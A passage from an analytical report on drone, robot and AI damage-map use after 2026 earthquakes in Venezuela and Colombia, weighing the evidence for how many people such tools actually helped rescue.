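El Espectador reports that the United States sent MQ-9 Reapers, large drones built for surveillance and attack, which surveyed collapsed buildings, passable roads and areas that needed help first. Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Surges Troops to Venezuela in Wake of Devastating Earthquakes* (2026) reports that US Southern Command announced at least 2,000 military personnel with drones and combat helicopters, but it doesn't name the type of drone. There is therefore better evidence that US military drones were present than that they were Reapers.

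A large drone can stay in the air for most of a day and cover roads that a small one would need many batteries to reach. But people on the ground can't tell whether it is armed, or whether its camera is following a road or a person, and some may hide from it. The El Espectador piece strongly favours drones but concedes that accepting help from a foreign military platform also means accepting the politics that come with it.

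Long-endurance drones don't need a military crew. In July 2026, China's Ministry of Emergency Management sent two Wing Loong drones to flooded parts of Guangxi. The Wing Loong is better known as an armed military aircraft, but these were emergency versions carrying mobile network equipment. They reconnected more than 180 users in an area without phone service, according to *Unmanned emergency solutions save lives* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper.

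If a military drone is the only suitable aircraft available, refusing it could leave crews driving towards a bridge they don't know has collapsed. The host government could accept the drone on published conditions: it carries no weapons, photographs damage and routes, sends the images to local commanders, and leaves on a fixed date. On the first day, a local commander could test whether the images arrive by asking for a picture of one road and timing the response. Residents would have to trust that the drone was unarmed unless an independent observer inspected it.

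### Damage maps and the search for remains

Catholic Relief Services and Caritas Venezuela used an AI tool called HASTE to identify badly damaged areas and decide where to help first, according to Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026), which draws on a Microsoft report. The UN's humanitarian office then shared the analysis with other organisations.

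HASTE works from satellite or aerial images. An operator labels some examples, trains a model for that disaster and reviews its estimates for the rest of the area. Training a new model each time should reduce the problem Manzini and colleagues had in Florida, where their model did poorly on disasters that weren't in its training data. But the result depends on the examples one person picks under time pressure. If the operator labels mostly apartment towers, the model may misjudge small houses on a hillside.

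Microsoft's documentation says that people must validate the results. A building can look intact from above even though its lower floors have collapsed, so checkers also need to visit some of the buildings the model has marked as undamaged to find any damage it missed. If they visit 60 of 1,000 such buildings at random and all 60 are sound, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the 1,000, or 50 buildings, are badly damaged.

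Faster maps are a real gain, but the figures their makers report do not show how much sooner help reached anyone. The World Food Programme says its tool SKAI delivers assessments 13 times faster than manual methods and costs 77% less, according to Ya Libnan. Ya Libnan also notes that HASTE's use in Venezuela does not establish a specific number of lives saved.

Venezuela's government flew its own mapping drones over La Guaira. In *Gobierno nacional despliega drones para evaluar daños en La Guaira*, a 4 July report for the state news agency, Teixeira (2026) wrote that the drones took high-resolution pictures for photogrammetry, which combines overlapping photographs into measured maps.

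By October, drones were helping to look for the dead. León (2026) reports in *Sistema de drones apoya con la búsqueda de víctimas en La Guaira* that three drones had joined the work to mark 2,500 points in the rubble. NTN24's *Escanearon escombros de edificios en La Guaira y detectaron decenas de puntos* reports at least 30 places where remains might lie. Crews had checked one and recovered a woman's arm. It is unclear how the 2,500 points relate to the 30 places.

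One confirmed location is almost no evidence of how often the system is right. For families, however, every marked point may be the place where a relative lies. The authorities should publish how many points crews have checked and how many of those held remains, keep heavy machinery away from unchecked points, and contact families before the press reports a find. They should also explain what a point means, because families may otherwise assume that 2,500 points mean 2,500 bodies.

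### Too many aircraft

Plaza described the drone response to the earthquakes in Venezuela as "clarity on the ground, but chaos in the air". Drones flew within minutes, and local authorities, foreign teams, the military and journalists all brought their own. He estimates that the number of drones becomes dangerous within about 18 hours of a disaster. Coordination usually begins to restore order after the first day. During the 2021 volcanic eruption in the Canary Islands, hundreds of drones reportedly arrived within 24 hours, and their operators eventually coordinated through a WhatsApp group.

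On 7 July 2025, a private drone flying in restricted airspace hit a helicopter taking part in the flood response in Kerr County, Texas. The helicopter had to make an emergency landing and could no longer fly, so responders lost an aircraft they needed. The drone had no role in the rescue, but even a perfectly tested rescue drone could cause the same accident if its crew didn't know where the helicopters were.

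A service could set aside a low band of airspace for registered local pilots and order everyone to land when a helicopter approaches. A ban on all unofficial drones would be the simplest rule, and events in Texas support one. But in Venezuela the specialised foreign squads took two days to arrive, and a neighbour with a camera drone might have been the only person able to look over a ruined street. The plan also has to work without a mobile network because, as Plaza points out, many systems for keeping drones apart depend on communications a disaster may destroy. Printed maps, fixed time slots and a radio channel would be crude but more dependable.

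Drone noise can also make survivors harder to hear. Caracas Chronicles reports that crowds and motorbikes in La Guaira made it hard to hear people under the rubble, and the Mexican army had to plead for silence. Fletcher described rescuers raising a hand so that all the machines would stop while someone listened. Tineo said that teams valued the night because it was quieter, but people told Plaza that thermal drones found survivors at night too, so the best hours for listening are also useful for thermal flights. The commander should schedule periods when no drone flies nearby, and drone tests should check whether the crew can land within a minute of someone raising a hand.

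### Fifty-four hours in Colombia

On 10 August 2026, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck western Colombia. Three days later, the official count was 273 dead and about 500 missing. An El Espectador article that urges governments to prepare for using drones describes a delay in accepting foreign search teams. On 11 August, the head of the national disaster agency recommended against requesting them because he considered Colombia's 23 brigades sufficient. Some offers went unanswered. The agency head then left office, and by the time Colombia announced that it would accept foreign teams, more than 54 of the crucial first 72 hours had passed.

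Venezuela accepted foreign teams immediately. Two days after the earthquakes, Fletcher said that 35 teams with more than 1,600 rescuers and over 100 dogs were in place, AFP reported. A little later, he told Correio Braziliense that there were 52 teams, 44 of them for search and rescue (*'Cada minuto conta', diz ao Correio chefe de ajuda humanitária da ONU*, 2026). He added that coordination was needed to get the right teams and equipment to the right places.

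Colombia had reasons to be cautious, since it has its own accredited search teams and uncertified foreign teams can create new risks, as the El Espectador piece acknowledges. But the government never published the assessment behind its claim that 23 brigades were enough. The two countries' death tolls don't show how much harm the delay did, because the earthquakes, buildings and populations differed.

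Still, no feature of a robot could have made up for those 54 hours. Ya Libnan reports that, according to Microsoft, HASTE's maps informed decisions within an hour of the Colombian earthquake. If that is right, some organisations had a damage map more than two days before the government agreed to let in foreign teams that could have used it. A government can avoid such a delay by certifying teams and agreeing on customs, radio frequencies and flight permission before the next earthquake.

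Accepting help isn't enough when crews lack basic equipment. Saltman, Soares and Araujo (2026) reported in *Venezuelans scour collapsed buildings by hand while government machinery stands unused* that almost a week after the Venezuelan earthquakes, people were digging by hand while a government excavator stood idle for lack of fuel. The Daily Herald reported that teams across La Guaira found people alive but couldn't reach them, often because they lacked the right equipment. Venezuelans told the newspaper that some foreign teams had located survivors and then left them because the structure was too dangerous.

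When crews already know of more survivors than they can dig out, finding more people doesn't lead to more rescues. Suppose crews can dig out four people a day and already know of six who are alive. If a drone finds six more, the crews can still rescue only four that day. The drone helps only if it reveals people who are quicker to free or a safer way to someone already located. Before buying another search robot, a service should ask how many located people its crews failed to reach in recent disasters. If there were many, the service would probably save more lives by spending the money on fuel, lifting equipment and engineers.

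A service that sends a search robot should plan what to do if the robot finds someone the crew can't free. The robot might carry a tube to supply water or keep a voice link open. If it can do neither and leaves, the search may only have made the person believe briefly that help had come.

### How many people robots have rescued

The deployments described here and earlier allow the following count by type.

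| Type | Reported result | What can be counted |
|---|---|---|
| Ground robots | Remains at the World Trade Center; no survivors in Mexico City or La Guaira | No live rescues |
| Small indoor drones | One man after 72 hours in Venezuela, and an unstated number of other finds | No independently confirmed rescue |
| Outdoor drones | Two hikers found alive in Australia; anecdotal reports from Venezuela | Two people, though they had also signalled to the drone |
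| Marine robots | Refugees rescued in the Mediterranean | Rescues reported, with no number |
| AI damage maps | Help in choosing where to send aid | No individual rescues |

In *CMU's Snakebot honored for search and rescue work after Mexico City earthquake*, Aupperlee describes EMILY, a surfboard-sized marine robot that carries rescue lines to people in the water and can tow them to safety. He says it has been used to rescue refugees. Its contribution is easier to establish than a search drone's because witnesses can see whom it reached, but those people might still have survived without it if a lifeguard or another boat had come.

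The table probably understates the total, since rescue services fly drones in thousands of searches and no public register records the results consistently. DJI, the largest maker of camera drones, keeps an online map of rescues involving drones that lists more than 1,000 people. The map is evidence that drones often take part in rescues, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate because it leaves out searches in which a drone found nobody, missed someone or delayed a crew.

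"Rescued by a drone" can also mean several things. The drone may have found someone nobody knew about, shown a crew the way to a person already located, or only flown at the same site. China Daily claims in its headline that unmanned systems save lives, but the results it reports include restored phone connections and deliveries. A phone connection can save someone who needs to call for help, but it would be wrong to count all 180 users as lives saved.

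The biggest difficulty is estimating what would have happened without the robot. Suppose a drone finds 20 trapped people, and crews get all of them out alive. Without the drone, dogs would have found 15 of them an hour later, which would have lowered each one's chance of survival by one percentage point. Nobody would have found the other five, and they would have died. The drone therefore saved 5 + 15 × 0.01 = 5.15 lives on average, although its manufacturer could truthfully report that it had located 20 survivors.

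It is also hard to isolate a search dog's contribution to a rescue. *The Americas' Four-Legged First Responders*, published by Diálogo Américas, credits a Venezuelan border collie named Tsunami with helping to locate more than 20 survivors. But Tsunami worked with a handler and human rescuers, and the article doesn't compare his searches with searches of similar buildings without a dog. It would also be unfair to compare his total with the snake robots' zero, because the robots arrived on the sixth day and went where dogs and people couldn't.

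The official figure of 6,462 rescues in Venezuela covers every method, so it can't be divided between robots, dogs and people either. Fletcher told the UN briefing that local communities were the key responders and that people went out to look for their neighbours from the first moment. Many of the rescues must have happened before any specialised team arrived. If a robot's maker cites the total alongside its product, readers may credit the robot with rescues that neighbours made.

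A rescue service can collect better evidence by filling in a short form for every search, whether or not it finds anyone. The form should state who first suspected that a person was there, what the robot added, when it arrived, when a crew reached the person and whether another method was available. Someone outside the supplier should decide what to credit to the robot. If there aren't enough drones for several similar districts, the service could draw lots to decide which get them first, then compare how long searches take and how many people survive. It is probably too late for such a comparison in Norway, where drones are already routine.
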